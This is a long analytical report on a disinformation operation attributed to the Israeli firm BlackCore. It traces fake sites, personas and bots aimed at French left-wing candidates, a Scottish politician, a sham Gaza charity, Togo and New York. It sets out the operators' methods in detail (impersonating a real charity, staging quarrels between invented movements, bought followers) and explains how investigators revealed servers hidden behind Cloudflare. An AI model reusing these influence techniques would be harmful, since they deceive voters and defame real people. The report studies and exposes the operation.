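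The Angolan government says Russian operatives paid local journalists as much as $24,000 to plant stories, according to *Angola Disrupts Russian Influence Effort* (2026) in ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command. The alleged method was more old-fashioned than BlackCore's because it involved buying space in real outlets, while BlackCore's trainees had an invented one.

Diarra's *Russia-Africa Information Warfare Exposed in Angola Spy Trial* (2026) reports that two men were convicted of terrorism and espionage and sentenced on 21 July 2026. They received eight and eleven years. *Angola* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report carried by allAfrica, also lists criminal association and illegal possession of currency among the offences. According to that report, the men were officially in the country to open a cultural centre, but their accusers believed they wanted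 to sway the 2027 elections.

An analysis of the trial published on allAfrica argues that Angola has moved from making allegations about information operations to prosecuting them as a matter of national security. According to Executive Digest's *Angola usa narrativa antiterrorista para aumentar vigilância* (2026), the research group Intelwatch argues that the government uses talk of terrorism and foreign interference to justify more surveillance and discourage dissent before the elections. The defence lawyers objected that the indictment lacked "concrete and objective facts". The allAfrica analysis and Intelwatch could both be right, since a government can face a real Russian operation and also use it for political ends.

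Prosecutors said that the Russians were working against the Angolan government, whereas BlackCore was very probably working for some part of it. An Angolan court might well treat BlackCore's work as an ordinary training contract. The difference is smaller for a voter on Facebook, because in both cases foreigners who were paid to influence Angolan politics would have helped produce what looked like local news.

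The Angolan government has had since June 2026 to respond to France's suspicions about BlackCore's work in Angola, which TRT World's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections* and other outlets reported that month. Neither Antipov nor Zazoom reports any comment from the government on the Citizen Lab's September findings. The Citizen Lab could not identify the trainees, so it is unclear which ministry reporters should ask.

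## The campaign against left-wing candidates in France

France elected its mayors and town councils on 15 and 22 March 2026. When Viginum detected Rokh Solis early that month, its operators had already been attacking LFI's candidates for several weeks. The French term for such a set of accounts, websites and methods is *mode opératoire informationnel*, which the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report* translates as "information manipulation set".

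Anne-Sophie Dhiver, Viginum's deputy head, told Pédech (*Ingérences numériques étrangères*, 2026) that the operators seemed to have used two storylines, one to ruin the reputation of LFI and some of its candidates, and the other to polarise national debate by exploiting France's Muslims. For the second, they invented two movements and a quarrel between them.

### The attacks on Delogu, Piquemal and Guiraud

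The operators targeted three members of parliament who were running for mayor: Sébastien Delogu in Marseille, François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix. They accused Delogu of a sexual crime and Piquemal of crimes against children, and attacked Guiraud over his pro-Palestinian positions. Viginum found the accusations manifestly inaccurate or misleading.

The attack on Delogu centred on "Le Blog de Sophie", a one-page website that the operators registered on 9 February. They wrote it in the voice of a woman who had supposedly worked for him. According to an accompanying video, she used the pseudonym "Sophie" because she feared reprisals. This also gave readers a reason why no journalist could find her.

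A Facebook page with the same name carried seven posts between 19 February and 5 March. One was the video, in which a woman speaks in an altered voice with her back to the camera. Another was a screenshot of a supposed conversation with Delogu. The matching X account dated from March 2025 and took that name on 18 February. It replied to three of Delogu's posts, where his followers would see the accusation.

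Somebody also pasted leaflets around Marseille with a QR code leading to the blog. The operators put nine photographs of these leaflets online, and Viginum identified five of the locations. So at least one person was in Marseille, though it could have been someone hired to put up the leaflets who knew nothing about the rest of the campaign. The photographs probably mattered as much as the leaflets, because they made an anonymous blog look like a local cause.

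On 19 February the operators registered another site, this time in Delogu's own name, with a letter in which he supposedly offered embarrassing merchandise to raise money for Gaza. They also ran a Facebook page that supposedly revealed who he was. They misspelled his name as "Delgou" four times in the page's address and contact details, which a political opponent in Marseille would be unlikely to do.

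The operators began their campaign against Piquemal with a Facebook page, created on 9 February, and registered a website two days later. On 24 February they posted on the page that "we are not alone", because a new website had dared to ask the questions that few people would. Viginum ties the page and the site to the same operation, so the operators were pretending to discover their own work, which could lead readers to think the two were independent critics.

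The operators put more work into impersonating a charity. Enfance et Partage is a French child-protection association, founded in 1977, with more than 10,000 followers on Facebook. In February the operators made a page with its name and logo, and from 15 to 22 February they filled it with exact copies of the association's posts. The page also listed the association's real website and telephone number. On 22 February they began adding their own posts, which complained in general terms that powerful people escape punishment for abusing children. They first named Piquemal between 25 and 27 February, in three misleading posts about a supposed judicial investigation.

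Borrowing the association's reputation was sensible, since a week of ordinary charity posts made the page look less like an attack page. But none of the three posts drew any reactions, and Viginum found nobody repeating the claim on Facebook or elsewhere. In March someone opened an X account with the association's name and logo but never posted from it, presumably because Le Monde's article of 9 March had made it useless.

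The operators did the least against Guiraud. They had two Facebook pages with the same profile and banner pictures, one new and one created in 2022 under a different name. The contact address on one page suggested a website like the one about Piquemal, but Viginum could not find it, and the operators may never have built it. In *Ingérence étrangère*, an article openly sympathetic to the candidates, Monnier and Roulot (2026) add that the attackers accused Guiraud of links to radical Islamism.

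Viginum's summary of the Guiraud pages mentions only criticism of his positions on the war between Israel and Hamas. Such criticism is ordinary campaign material, and it would have been outside Viginum's remit if Guiraud's opponents in Roubaix had published it under their own names. The deception in his case was mainly about who was behind the criticism and how many people agreed with it.

### A guide for Muslim voters and two invented movements

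The operators' most elaborate work was a site called "L'Alternative 2026", which they registered on 9 February, the same day as the Sophie blog. They presented it as a citizens' initiative to help Muslims find the candidate in each town who would best represent their interests. The site had a map of 108 left-wing candidates, most of them from LFI or on lists that LFI supported. A programme next to the map included a religious legal system.

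The operators put the candidates' names beside the programme and left readers to conclude that LFI had made a bargain with Islamists, a charge its opponents already make. This could work without any statement from the candidates. The guide addressed Muslims, but it probably served the operators best when it alarmed non-Muslims.

The guide was unknown, so the operators gave it apparent supporters and opponents to make it alarming. They revived the name of Forsane Alizza ("Knights of Pride"), a real Islamist group of about fifteen people that was active between 2010 and 2012 and has since been dissolved, to act as a supporter. The opponent was Renaissance Catholique Nationale, an invented movement that warned of France's decline and of radical Islam. Its name closely resembles that of Renaissance Catholique, a real conservative movement founded in 1988.

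On 24 February the Catholic movement's TikTok account posted a video warning against a "new website" that claimed to guide voters in the municipal elections, with a picture of the guide. On 2 March a Facebook page took the name Forsane Alizza and shared a link to the guide with approval. Each post looked like one side of a real argument. Viginum thinks the purpose was probably to provoke reactions, so that both sides became more visible and the place of Muslims in French society became a subject of the election campaign.

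Like the attack on Delogu, the quarrel included offline activity. A TikTok video from 9 February shows a man waving the Catholic movement's flag in front of the Sorbonne in Paris. Another man holds up a leaflet that resembles the Marseille leaflets in layout and also has a QR code.

The dates of registration show that the invented movements were older than the sites about the election:

| Registered | Website | What the operators presented it as |
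|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Renaissance Catholique Nationale | A Catholic nationalist movement |
| 14 September 2025 | Forsane Alizza | An Islamist group that had come back |
| 9 February 2026 | Le Blog de Sophie | The testimony of a former colleague of Delogu |
| 9 February 2026 | L'Alternative 2026 | A voting guide for Muslims |
| 11 February 2026 | Site about Piquemal | Critical questions about a candidate |
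| 19 February 2026 | Site in Delogu's name | Delogu's own fund-raising for Gaza |

The Forsane Alizza site consisted of a single picture, and the operators used it months before the mayoral campaigns began. In October 2025, members and staff of the Rassemblement National received WhatsApp messages from a British number. The messages announced that Forsane Alizza had returned to fight for Muslims' rights and accused the party of silencing Muslim voices. On 13 October, 39 Vietnamese profiles posted links promoting the site under a Facebook post by Julien Odoul, one of the party's deputies.

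Far-right politicians were a good choice of recipient because they had strong reasons to talk about an Islamist threat. The news site Atlantico reported the handful of WhatsApp messages on 8 October, giving the operators genuine press coverage, which their fake comments rarely did.

The operators may have planned all this for the municipal elections from the start, but it seems at least as likely that they built the two movements for a broader anti-Muslim campaign and then used them for the election when a client or an opportunity came along. The TikTok account supports the second explanation, because it had posted anti-Muslim videos in English for audiences outside France before the operators renamed it in August 2025.

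### How Viginum connected the pieces

Viginum first had to show that six websites and a few dozen accounts were connected, because different groups with similar politics could have run them.

For the four sites from February 2026, it relied on how they were built. All four used the same version of the same template for WordPress, a common program for building websites. One image on the Sophie blog had the same author's name in its file data as eight images on two of the other sites. All four sites also used Cloudflare, a service that sits between a website and its visitors and hides the address of the server hosting the site.

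Viginum got around Cloudflare by using pingbacks, a WordPress feature that lets one site notify another that it has linked to it. Unless the owner has turned the feature off, the server that receives the notification responds without going through Cloudflare, which reveals the server's IP address. Viginum found that all four sites had the same address.

A shared address is weak evidence on its own, because a commercial host often keeps many unrelated customers on one address. The template is also common. But sites are very unlikely to share an address, template, image author and ten-day registration period by chance. Viginum had high confidence that the sites formed a single system, potentially the work of a single operator. It linked the two older sites to the others through the accounts that promoted them, because their technical features were different.

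The accounts left more traces than the websites. On the three main Facebook pages, two about Delogu and one about Piquemal, Viginum counted 338 comments from 138 users. Forty-eight of the users had commented on at least two of the pages, and three had commented on all three. This overlap is weaker evidence of inauthentic activity than it seems, because a genuine reader in Marseille might well comment on both pages about Delogu. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for what happened around 21 February, when one of the Delogu pages received more than a hundred comments within a very short time, although it had no visibility until then.

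Five of the 138 users also shared the pages' posts. Their accounts were created on 11 and 12 February, had male, English-sounding names such as "Hanley Dolton", and listed American cities, including Chicago, as their homes. Men living in Chicago would have no obvious reason to join Facebook and take an interest in the Toulouse mayoral race the following week.

A separate set of at least 39 accounts, with names like Claire Martin, shared the material in Facebook groups. Viginum found that these groups mostly discussed French politics and often had a satirical or protesting tone. The same personas joined both a group for right-wing activists and one for a left that is "not pro-Hamas". One account, which posed as a Frenchwoman interested in politics called "Manon Berger", joined five groups in two days in September 2025. It later changed its name to "Forsane Alizza" and posed as an Islamist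 organisation.

The Sophie account on X had 416 followers on 5 March. Of these, 403 had joined X on 4 March, and 401 had no followers themselves. Three days later the account had 13 followers, exactly 403 fewer, so X had probably suspended the whole batch. Nine of the 13 belonged to a network of fake accounts that mostly reposted ELNET, a pro-Israeli organisation.

Bought followers don't show who runs an account, because an enemy or a prankster could have bought them. Someone unconnected to the Piquemal site could likewise have arranged for the 21 accounts to post its link just after midnight on 6 March. The best evidence of a single operation is that some personas were used in more than one part of it. "Lea Leclerc" had the same profile and cover photographs on X and Facebook. On X the persona helped to spread the Sophie material about Marseille, and on Facebook it shared a post from the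 page about Piquemal in Toulouse.

### The four criteria

Viginum organises its findings by the four criteria of foreign digital interference set out in the decree that created the service. Nicolas Roche, who heads the secretariat for defence and national security, to which Viginum belongs, explained the criteria to members of parliament at a hearing on 25 March 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2026). He said the two most important are the artificial spread of the content and the seriousness of the threat to the nation. He added that the inaccuracy of the content is a real criterion but not a major one.

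Roche explained that ranking by saying that Viginum should not become a "ministry of truth". The service looks mainly for covert methods, and it leaves alone foreigners who speak openly and anything that French people say to one another, however false. In a hearing on 28 April, transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2026), Roche gave the example of Donald Trump's supporters in the United States. He said that someone with 60 million followers has no need to hide and is engaging in influence or propaganda.

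Viginum classed the criminal accusations against candidates and the staged quarrel, with its false voting guide, as **inaccurate or misleading content**. Marc-Antoine Brillant, the head of Viginum, said at the April hearing that about 80% of what it sees is true material used misleadingly, and that only 20% of operations create falsehoods. Rokh Solis belongs to that minority because it used an invented accuser, a copied charity and non-existent movements, which made it an easier case than most. The pages about Guiraud would have been harder for Viginum to judge on their own.

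**Artificial or automated, massive and deliberate spread.** The batches of comments and followers show that the spread was artificial, and their timing makes an accident implausible. The operators also deliberately promoted the voting guide by paying a service called ABNewswire to place an article about it on legitimate sites, including the Associated Press's. It is harder to call the spread massive, because there were only a few hundred comments and Viginum found only five occasions on which anyone shared the guide on social media. However, Dhiver described interference to Pédech as the spread of such content or the *intention* to spread it. On that reading, an operation can meet the criterion even if it reaches almost nobody.

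**Involvement of a foreign actor.** Viginum found technical traces that pointed to Israel and concluded that a foreign actor was involved at least indirectly.

Viginum concluded that the activity was liable to harm the nation's fundamental interests because the operators had deliberately tried to alter the information available to citizens in an election, both by defaming candidates and by exploiting Muslims to divide the public. Viginum also based its overall finding on the operation's complexity, duration and extent.

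The criterion of a threat to the nation's interests seems to concern what an operation could do and what the people behind it were trying to do. It therefore seems compatible with Dhiver's statement that the operations detected during the campaign were not of a kind to have altered voters' information, which was about what happened. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, drew the same distinction in his reply to Piquemal, in *Ingérences étrangères lors des élections municipales*, where he called the interference fairly inconspicuous but said that its malicious character was obvious.

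Meeting all four criteria also does not amount to legal proof. As Brillant told the deputies, Viginum only collects and analyses indications. Proving who was responsible is the job of other services, chiefly intelligence agencies. He added that Viginum can sometimes connect an operation to a known set of methods in six hours, but that a new set may take two and a half months. Rokh Solis was new, and Viginum published its findings about three months after the operation was detected.

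### How many people saw it

The five shares of the voting guide and the lack of response to the charity page fit Viginum's overall finding that the campaign had very little visibility. Dhiver said that none of the four operations Viginum detected during the election campaign had spread beyond its own network of accounts and sites. The four were Rokh Solis, two pro-Russian operations and Hydras Danbau, which used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 websites.

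For comparison, The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026) reports that a false story linking President Macron to Jeffrey Epstein was viewed more than a million times on 5 February before the site carrying it shut down later that day. Viginum attributes that story to the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. It reports nothing close to that reach for Rokh Solis.

The TikTok account of the invented Catholic movement had 112,500 followers and 430,000 likes, a far larger nominal audience than any other part of the operation. Much of this audience may date from when the account posted in English about terrorism in London, and those followers would not have been voting in Toulouse. Some followers may also have been fake. The few comments under its videos came from about ten accounts, which had also liked posts by other accounts in the network. Without view counts for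 the February videos, however, one cannot rule out that some reached French voters.

The radio station Sud Radio also posted about the voting guide on X, and fake accounts from the network replied with links to the site. The station may have been exposing the guide or taking it at face value, but either way its post publicized the guide.

The interruption of the operation may partly explain its low visibility. Dhiver credited the public exposure of the operations and the technical details shared with platforms. After Le Monde's article, the operators had lost most of their central personas for the last days before the vote, when they would most have wanted to use them. The poor results up to 9 March therefore do not show what Rokh Solis would have achieved by 15 March, but they suggest that it was not going well, because the fake charity and the Sophie blog had already been online for weeks.

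Roche told deputies in March that the operations had had "very little impact and very little visibility". Brillant was more careful a month later, saying that Viginum counts an impact only when somebody's behaviour changes, however many views a post gets. He thinks no serious scientific study has yet found a reliable way to measure that. If he is right, Roche had grounds for saying that the operations had little visibility, but not that they had little impact.

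Brillant described the opposite case. In 2024 Viginum followed fake accounts connected to a supposed non-governmental organisation in Azerbaijan, which were commenting on the unrest in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. Their posts had only a few dozen views, but he thought they had probably hardened the positions of some pro-independence leaders.

Other politicians doubt that any of this changes votes. At the same hearing, Sylvie Josserand, a deputy of the Rassemblement National, quoted Viginum's own 2025 publication, which puts false information at 0.16% of the time people in France spend on media. She concluded that its influence was tiny. The figure is a good reason not to blame every election result on disinformation, but it is a national average and has little bearing on the effect of leaflets posted in the streets of one city accusing a candidate of a crime.

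### The candidates' account of the harm

The leaflets are a large part of Delogu's complaint. *Opération d'ingérence étrangère dans les élections municipales*, his written question to the interior minister, says that people pasted them on official election noticeboards in two districts of Marseille, stuck them on private cars and handed them out. If so, there were more leaflets than Viginum's nine photographs show. Measures of online visibility do not count them, and a passer-by could read the headline without scanning the code.

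Delogu also describes an email of 1 March from someone who claimed to be an independent investigative journalist. The sender gave him 48 hours to respond publicly to the allegations, implied that they would be publicized if he kept silent, and then contacted him on his personal phone through WhatsApp. Delogu went to the police the next day. Viginum does not mention this person in its findings on Rokh Solis. The supposed journalist may have been working for the operators, as Delogu believes, or may have read the blog and tried to exploit the allegations independently.

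If the journalist was part of the operation, the 48-hour deadline was a clever tactic because it made Delogu choose between publicizing an obscure accusation by answering it and risking looking guilty by staying silent. The operators could have put him in that position even if nobody else had read the accusation.

Monnier and Roulot report that Delogu's staff spent several days answering journalists, trying to trace the rumours and preparing complaints when they should have been campaigning. This harm does not depend on how many voters saw the posts, and it is more believable than a claim that the posts changed votes, but the only witnesses to it are on Delogu's side.

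Piquemal's campaign manager, Inès Djelida, makes a stronger claim in *French municipal elections hit with foreign interference allegations* (Schumann, 2026): "we are certain this had an impact on the second round". But she was referring to fake advertisements that appeared on the weekend of 22 March on the second-hand marketplace Vinted, in the game Candy Crush, on betting sites and beside articles from the regional newspaper La Dépêche du Midi. The advertisements combined Piquemal's slogan with racist messages and stayed up for about four hours during the legal pause in campaigning before the vote, when he could hardly respond. Djelida thought thousands of people might have seen them.

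The candidates' most confident statement about lost votes concerns those advertisements, but nobody has connected the advertisements to this operation, and they may have come from somebody else. According to Monnier and Roulot, Viginum could not establish a link between the advertisements and Rokh Solis, and Piquemal complained to them that Viginum's findings did not cover the advertisements at all.

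Guiraud won easily in Roubaix, Delogu dropped out in Marseille on the evening of the first round, and Piquemal lost the runoff in Toulouse to the sitting mayor, Jean-Luc Moudenc, who took 53.17% of the vote. The operators had done the least against Guiraud, but three cities with different rivals and histories are far too few for a comparison. In Toulouse, a little over 3% of the voters would have had to switch sides to change the result. The reactions that Viginum could trace to the posts about Piquemal came largely from fake accounts rather than Toulouse voters.

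## Scotland, New York, Togo and a fake charity for Gaza

While tracing the French campaign, Viginum came across activity aimed at Scotland, New York, Togo and people who wanted to help Gaza. It published much less about these cases than about Marseille or Toulouse. One of its four criteria for foreign digital interference is possible harm to the French nation, so it had no reason to test comments on a Scottish politician against them. So when Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, spoke on 11 June of foreign digital interference in these places, he was using the term more loosely than Viginum does for France.

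### Scotland

Scotland elected its parliament on 7 May 2026. Viginum found that a group of automated accounts on X had apparently targeted John Swinney, the First Minister, and his Scottish National Party (SNP) four times between 6 January and 8 May. At least 256 accounts left about 1,400 comments in English. Swinney's own account received 652 of them, the SNP's 338 and the First Minister's official account 112. Viginum gives no breakdown of the remaining 300 or so.

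These bots usually commented on lifestyle and cryptocurrency posts. Their Scottish comments were probably targeted, because almost four in five went to three accounts belonging to one politician, his party and his office. Bots of this kind sometimes reply to well-known people just to look active, but that is unlikely to explain such a concentration. But each bot left only five or six comments on average in four months, and some may have come too late to affect the vote, because the period Viginum gives ends the day after the polls closed.

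Viginum does not quote any of the comments or describe their content. In *Israeli tech firm targeted John Swinney in election misinformation campaign, France says*, an article for the Scottish political magazine Holyrood, Paterson (2026) wrote that the French authorities accused the firm of spreading misinformation about Swinney. But in its passage on Scotland, Viginum does not identify a false statement or even say that the comments were hostile.

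The best evidence that the comments Viginum counted were hostile comes from the SNP. In STV News' *Israeli tech firm accused of interfering in Scottish election*, a party spokesperson said that during the campaign its posts had drawn "an unprecedented level of negative reactions and comments" from accounts that looked like AI-generated bots. The people who run a party's accounts would notice such a change. But the spokesperson was describing all the party's social media platforms, while Viginum counted comments on X, so the SNP may have been describing several sets of bots or mistaking some real critics for bots. The party also made this statement after Viginum had published its findings, when it was natural to attribute the campaign's unpleasant comments to bots.

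The spokesperson called the French findings "deeply concerning" and asked for a thorough investigation. They also said the SNP's "people powered" digital campaign had countered the attacks and helped the party to a landslide. This account is flattering to the party and would be hard to check without knowing how many voters read the comments.

Swinney also called the reports deeply concerning. He wanted urgent steps against foreign online interference, beginning with the UK Government, which is responsible for national security. He said it should give "hostile state online interference" a far higher priority. However, the French authorities had not linked the Scottish activity to any government or client, as Paterson (2026) pointed out in July in *How disinformation attacks targeted the Scottish election*. When the magazine asked what the Scottish Government had since discussed with London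 or Paris, a spokesperson did not say and repeated Swinney's call for action.

Much of the press coverage suggested that Swinney was targeted because of his position on Gaza. According to Novara Media's *Israeli Cyber Firm ‘Meddled in Scotland and New York Elections’* (2026), he is one of the few British politicians to have described Israel's killings in Gaza as a genocide, and he led a ban on public financial aid for arms companies that supply Israel's military. The three candidates whom the operators attacked in France were also pro-Palestinian, which is consistent with that motive. But Swinney had many opponents in an election year who cared more about Scottish independence or the health service than about Gaza, and any of them could have bought comments. Glenton's *UK election interference* (2026), published by the left-wing British site The Canary, presents the case as an allegation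 that Israel itself tried to shape the election. Viginum's evidence concerns a private outfit that probably works from Israel and does not show that the Israeli state gave the order.

The link to BlackCore is indirect. The bots that commented on Swinney's posts had also promoted a fake charity for Gaza, whose website shared technical infrastructure with BlackCore's. This would be good evidence of BlackCore's involvement in Scotland if the bots worked only for BlackCore. But they usually posted about lifestyle and cryptocurrency, which suggests that they may have had other customers. In that case, someone with no connection to BlackCore could have hired them for the Scottish operation.

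At the prices NATO StratCom COE paid in its market test, 1,400 comments would cost about €20, though comments tailored to each post by a language model might cost more. At such prices, the operators might even have acted without a client, perhaps to test the bots or to have an example to show buyers. Brillant allowed for a similar possibility in the French case when he said Viginum had not identified the sponsors, "if indeed they exist".

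### Sadaqah Palestine

The bots promoted a charity called "Sadaqah Palestine". *Sadaqah* is an Arabic word for voluntary giving, and many genuine Muslim charities use it in their names. Somebody bought the domain sadaqahpalestine.com on 12 February 2025 and let it expire a year later.

The website had disappeared by the time Guiton and Benjakob investigated it for Libération and Haaretz, but Bing had kept a copy of one page. The page described a non-political, non-profit organisation that helped Palestinian families, children and refugees and worked "in full transparency", and it included a card payment form. Glenton, quoting Haaretz, adds that the page said ordinary donors had to step in because USAID, the American aid agency, and UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had halted most of their work.

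The reporters found no trace of the organisation apart from these online remains. It was not in the British charity register or, according to the Haaretz passages Glenton quotes, in similar American, EU or Israeli records.

Three social media accounts directed people to the site. The X account was created in December 2012, but its owner changed its username and began posting in February 2025. Its profile gave its location as Palestine, while X's data placed it in the United Kingdom. Its banner was a photograph of a woman holding a little girl in Gaza City. A photographer for the Turkish news agency Anadolu took it in October 2023, and many newspapers printed it.

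An Instagram account had the same logo. Its four visible posts, all from 21 February 2025, were three videos of children and a picture of Unicef parcels. Each asked for donations through a link that no longer works and may never have worked. Nearly 70 of the account's 230 followers were women's profiles with Russian names and other signs of mass production, such as stray digits in the usernames.

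On X, most of the replies to the charity's posts came from supposed American fitness coaches and influencers, or from accounts in Vietnam. Many of these accounts were new, had few or no followers, and had posted only replies. Viginum also examined the commenting accounts and found that a language model had written their comments. The accounts behaved the same way as those that later commented on the pages attacking the French candidates.

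Bots can't donate, so the operators paid for advertisements to reach real people. Meta's public ad library shows that the charity's Facebook profile, which had about 4,000 followers, bought four campaigns aimed at British audiences between 27 October and 4 November 2025. The largest ran for six days and reached a little over 2,000 Meta accounts. It used the Gaza City photograph and promised that a donation would immediately provide food, water and medical help.

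Guiton and Benjakob think the site was a "honeypot", a decoy meant to trap visitors. They suggest the operators might have wanted visitors' money, personal data, or both, and raise the possibility of malicious software. They could not establish the site's purpose, who ordered it, or whether it worked. Nobody has shown that any donor paid or that the card form could take a payment.

The site looks like a poor way to make money. If one in a hundred of the people the largest campaign reached had given £20, the operators would have collected about £400. Collecting personal data seems a somewhat better explanation, because even a short list of British people who care about Gaza could be valuable to a firm that sells influence operations. But there is no sign that anyone compiled or used such a list.

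The operators may also have wanted a pro-Palestinian identity with an existing history to use in a later campaign. In France, they kept the name of an Islamist group in reserve for months before using it in the municipal elections. The charity's X account stopped posting in December 2025 and nobody renewed its domain, so they seem to have dropped any such plan for it.

The technical link to BlackCore is more direct for the charity than for Scotland. The charity's domain used the mail server of another domain, which had shared a machine with one of BlackCore's subdomains. But the charity's domain is six months older than blackcore.online, so the charity may have been an earlier project of the people who became BlackCore, or the work of a supplier BlackCore later used. Guiton and Benjakob write only of one or more operators linked to BlackCore, and they caution that different people could have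 run the donation page and the three accounts.

### Togo

A telephone number on the charity's website led Viginum to a TikTok account called "deepdiveafrica", which dates from 10 April 2025. A second TikTok account, "africa_real_news", had almost the same posts. Viewers would have taken both for African news channels, but their listed location was Israel.

Viginum describes only two of the posts on "deepdiveafrica". One promoted the opening of an Israeli hospital in Togo for humanitarian purposes. The other carried the logo of "Politizando Angola", the brand that joined the same Facebook groups as the fake Angolan personas. The hospital post favours Israel more obviously than anyone in Togolese politics, so the client could as easily have been someone who wanted good publicity for Israel in West Africa as a Togolese politician. The post might also have been filler to make the channel look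 like a news source.

The other trace is the set of Fiverr orders for AI-made videos, which Viginum thinks were for audiences in Togo or Gabon. The customer, "paullussac", seems to have ordered the charity's logo too, and left reviews for two video sellers. One offered animated AI stories with lip-synced characters, and the other offered animations of a logo spray-painted on a wall.

A video of a painted wall could make an invented movement appear to have supporters in the street, as the photographs of leaflets did in Marseille. This is only a guess based on the seller's advertisement, because Viginum doesn't describe the finished videos or show that anyone published them. A Fiverr review shows that a customer bought something, but any other detail about the purchase depends on what the customer chose to write.

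One of the 48 Angolan personas that Viginum found changed its name from "Ana Dos Santos" to "Kodjo Mensah", which is a much more likely name for a man from Togo or Ghana than for one from Angola. The operators may have been moving the account to a new country, but Viginum does not draw this conclusion, and a single name change is weak evidence.

Meta's August report is more useful here than anything Viginum found. Meta found partisan content in Togo and Gabon, which is good reason to believe that somebody in Israel, probably BlackCore, ran political accounts aimed at the two countries.

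No published evidence connects any of this with a particular vote. Togo held municipal elections in July 2025, and Gabon elected a president two days after "deepdiveafrica" appeared, but neither of the two posts Viginum describes is about an election. It is also unknown who paid for the videos, how many people in Togo saw them, and which side the partisan accounts took.

### New York

The traces in New York come from the French campaign's fake personas, which were active in American Facebook groups for part of October 2025. On 6 and 7 October, two of them, "Julie Simon" and "Théo Blanc", shared posts from the page of Andrew Cuomo, then a candidate for mayor of New York City. Personas from the same set began joining local groups the next day.

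Viginum wrongly calls Cuomo the Democratic candidate. Cuomo, a former governor of New York State, lost the Democratic primary to Zohran Mamdani in June 2025. He then ran as an independent in the election of 4 November and lost to Mamdani again, by about nine percentage points. The error makes the two accounts that shared Cuomo's posts appear to have been helping the favourite, when they were helping his main rival. Mamdani is a prominent critic of Israel, so help for Cuomo would fit the choice of targets in France and Scotland.

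It is a lot to build on two personas, however, and the groups make the picture less clear:

| Date in October 2025 | Group that the personas joined | Place or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Ozone Park Residents Association | A neighbourhood in Queens, New York |
| 8 October | Morris Park In The Bronx | A neighbourhood in the Bronx, New York |
| 8 October | #WalkAway Campaign | A movement urging Americans to leave the Democratic Party |
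| 8 October | Mastrick, Sheddocksley & Summerhill Community Council | A part of Aberdeen, Scotland |
| 8 October | Bunge La Nyangores | Apparently a district in Kenya |
| 12 October | This is Woodhaven, NYC | A neighbourhood in Queens, New York |
| Day unknown | Brockton Political Central | A city in Massachusetts |

The personas joined groups for three New York neighbourhoods within five days, a month before the election, which is unlikely to be an accident. Joining the #WalkAway group would also make sense for someone campaigning for Cuomo, who needed the votes of people who disliked the Democratic candidate. But the personas joined a Kenyan group on the same day, and more of them joined the group for Brockton, which is in another state, than the one for Woodhaven. Whoever ran them may have been joining community groups in several countries, with New York as one interest among others.

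The Aberdeen group is the only sign in Viginum's list that the French personas were ever used to target Scotland. They joined it three months before the first comments on Swinney's posts, which were on a different platform. Given the other groups they joined that day, it would be rash to treat this as preparation for the Scottish election.

Viginum gives the number of accounts for only three of the groups. Four accounts joined the #WalkAway group, four joined Woodhaven's and six joined Brockton's. The accounts were poorly disguised, since members of a neighbourhood group in Queens would have seen requests to join from "Luc Dupont", "Elise Martin", "Julien Garcia" and "Amélie Charpentier". Viginum does not report that any of them posted in the groups, and joining a group does not in itself influence anybody. The two personas shared Cuomo's own posts, so the deception was about who was sharing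 them.

The small cluster of automated accounts that Meta found targeting the mayoral race offers some support. These may be the accounts that Viginum found, or others from the same network. More than two million people voted in the election.

The link to BlackCore is as strong as the link between BlackCore and the French campaign, because the same personas took part in both. It doesn't depend on the bots or the charity. But the operators used old accounts and often renamed them, so a persona working for BlackCore in February 2026 might have belonged to someone else in October 2025. In 2024 and early 2025, accounts from this set had joined groups for South Asians in Chicago and for people selling cars in Kentucky, which seem to reflect the interests of earlier owners.

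Newspaper readers could not have guessed how little there was to the New York case. Daily Maverick's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes, France says* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of election interference in NYC, Scotland* are both Reuters reports with New York in the headline. "Suspected" was fair, and the reports accurately conveyed what Brillant had told the press, which was that the operators' methods appeared to have been used for interference operations in several places, including "the 2025 municipal election in New York". But he listed New York alongside Scotland, where Viginum had counted at least 256 accounts, and Angola, where it had found 48, which made the cases sound comparable. The short version in The Jerusalem Post gave no figures to correct that impression.

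TRT World's headline omitted that this was a suspicion and reported France as saying that BlackCore "meddled" in elections in New York, Scotland, Angola and Togo. Paterson's July article likewise says BlackCore targeted candidates in Angola and Togo "in their respective elections". Brillant had used the word "election" only for Scotland and New York. Viginum published nothing about a candidate or a vote in Togo, and Angola's next general election is not until 2027.

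## How the operations were traced to BlackCore

Tracing an influence operation means finding out who ran the accounts, which company they worked for, and who paid, and each takes different evidence. A platform is best placed to find out who ran an account because it can see the devices and connections people used to log in. Investigators can identify the company from rented servers, software and staff. The client is the hardest to find because identifying one usually takes a payment record, a message or a witness.

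Identifying the person who runs a fake account does not necessarily identify the company running the campaign or its client. A freelancer who runs fake accounts for BlackCore may run others for a competitor, and the company that runs a campaign may be a subcontractor that never met the client. Even good evidence that BlackCore's people controlled an account is therefore weak evidence of who ordered its posts.

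Viginum works from public material, and further steps in the French system can follow its analysis. In an Assemblée nationale transcript, a speaker describing the foreign ministry's work told deputies that Viginum analyses the methods and that the process leads, where appropriate, to attribution to a foreign power.

### What a shared server shows

Every website runs on a machine with a numerical address, and public databases record which domains have used each address. Two domains with the same address may have the same owner. The likelihood depends mostly on how many other domains use that address.

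Viginum found only three other domains on the server that hosted proposals.blackcore.online: electric-marinade.com, omrisystems.com and balckcore.com, which looks like BlackCore's own name with two letters swapped. A cheap commercial host would probably have put many unrelated domains on the same address. The server also exposed part of its configuration. A program running on it used a database at electric-marinade.com and accepted requests from a page at omrisystems.com, so those two domains were part of one working system and didn't merely share a server.

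In the nearly worthless example, the Fiverr customer who seems to have ordered the fake charity's logo also left a review for a website made for a company in Israel. Viginum found that this company's domain used the same four addresses as blackcore.online. But three of the four are standard addresses that Wix, a large Israeli website-building service, gives its customers' sites, and a huge number of unrelated businesses use them. The overlap shows little more than that both sites used Wix, which Viginum does not mention.

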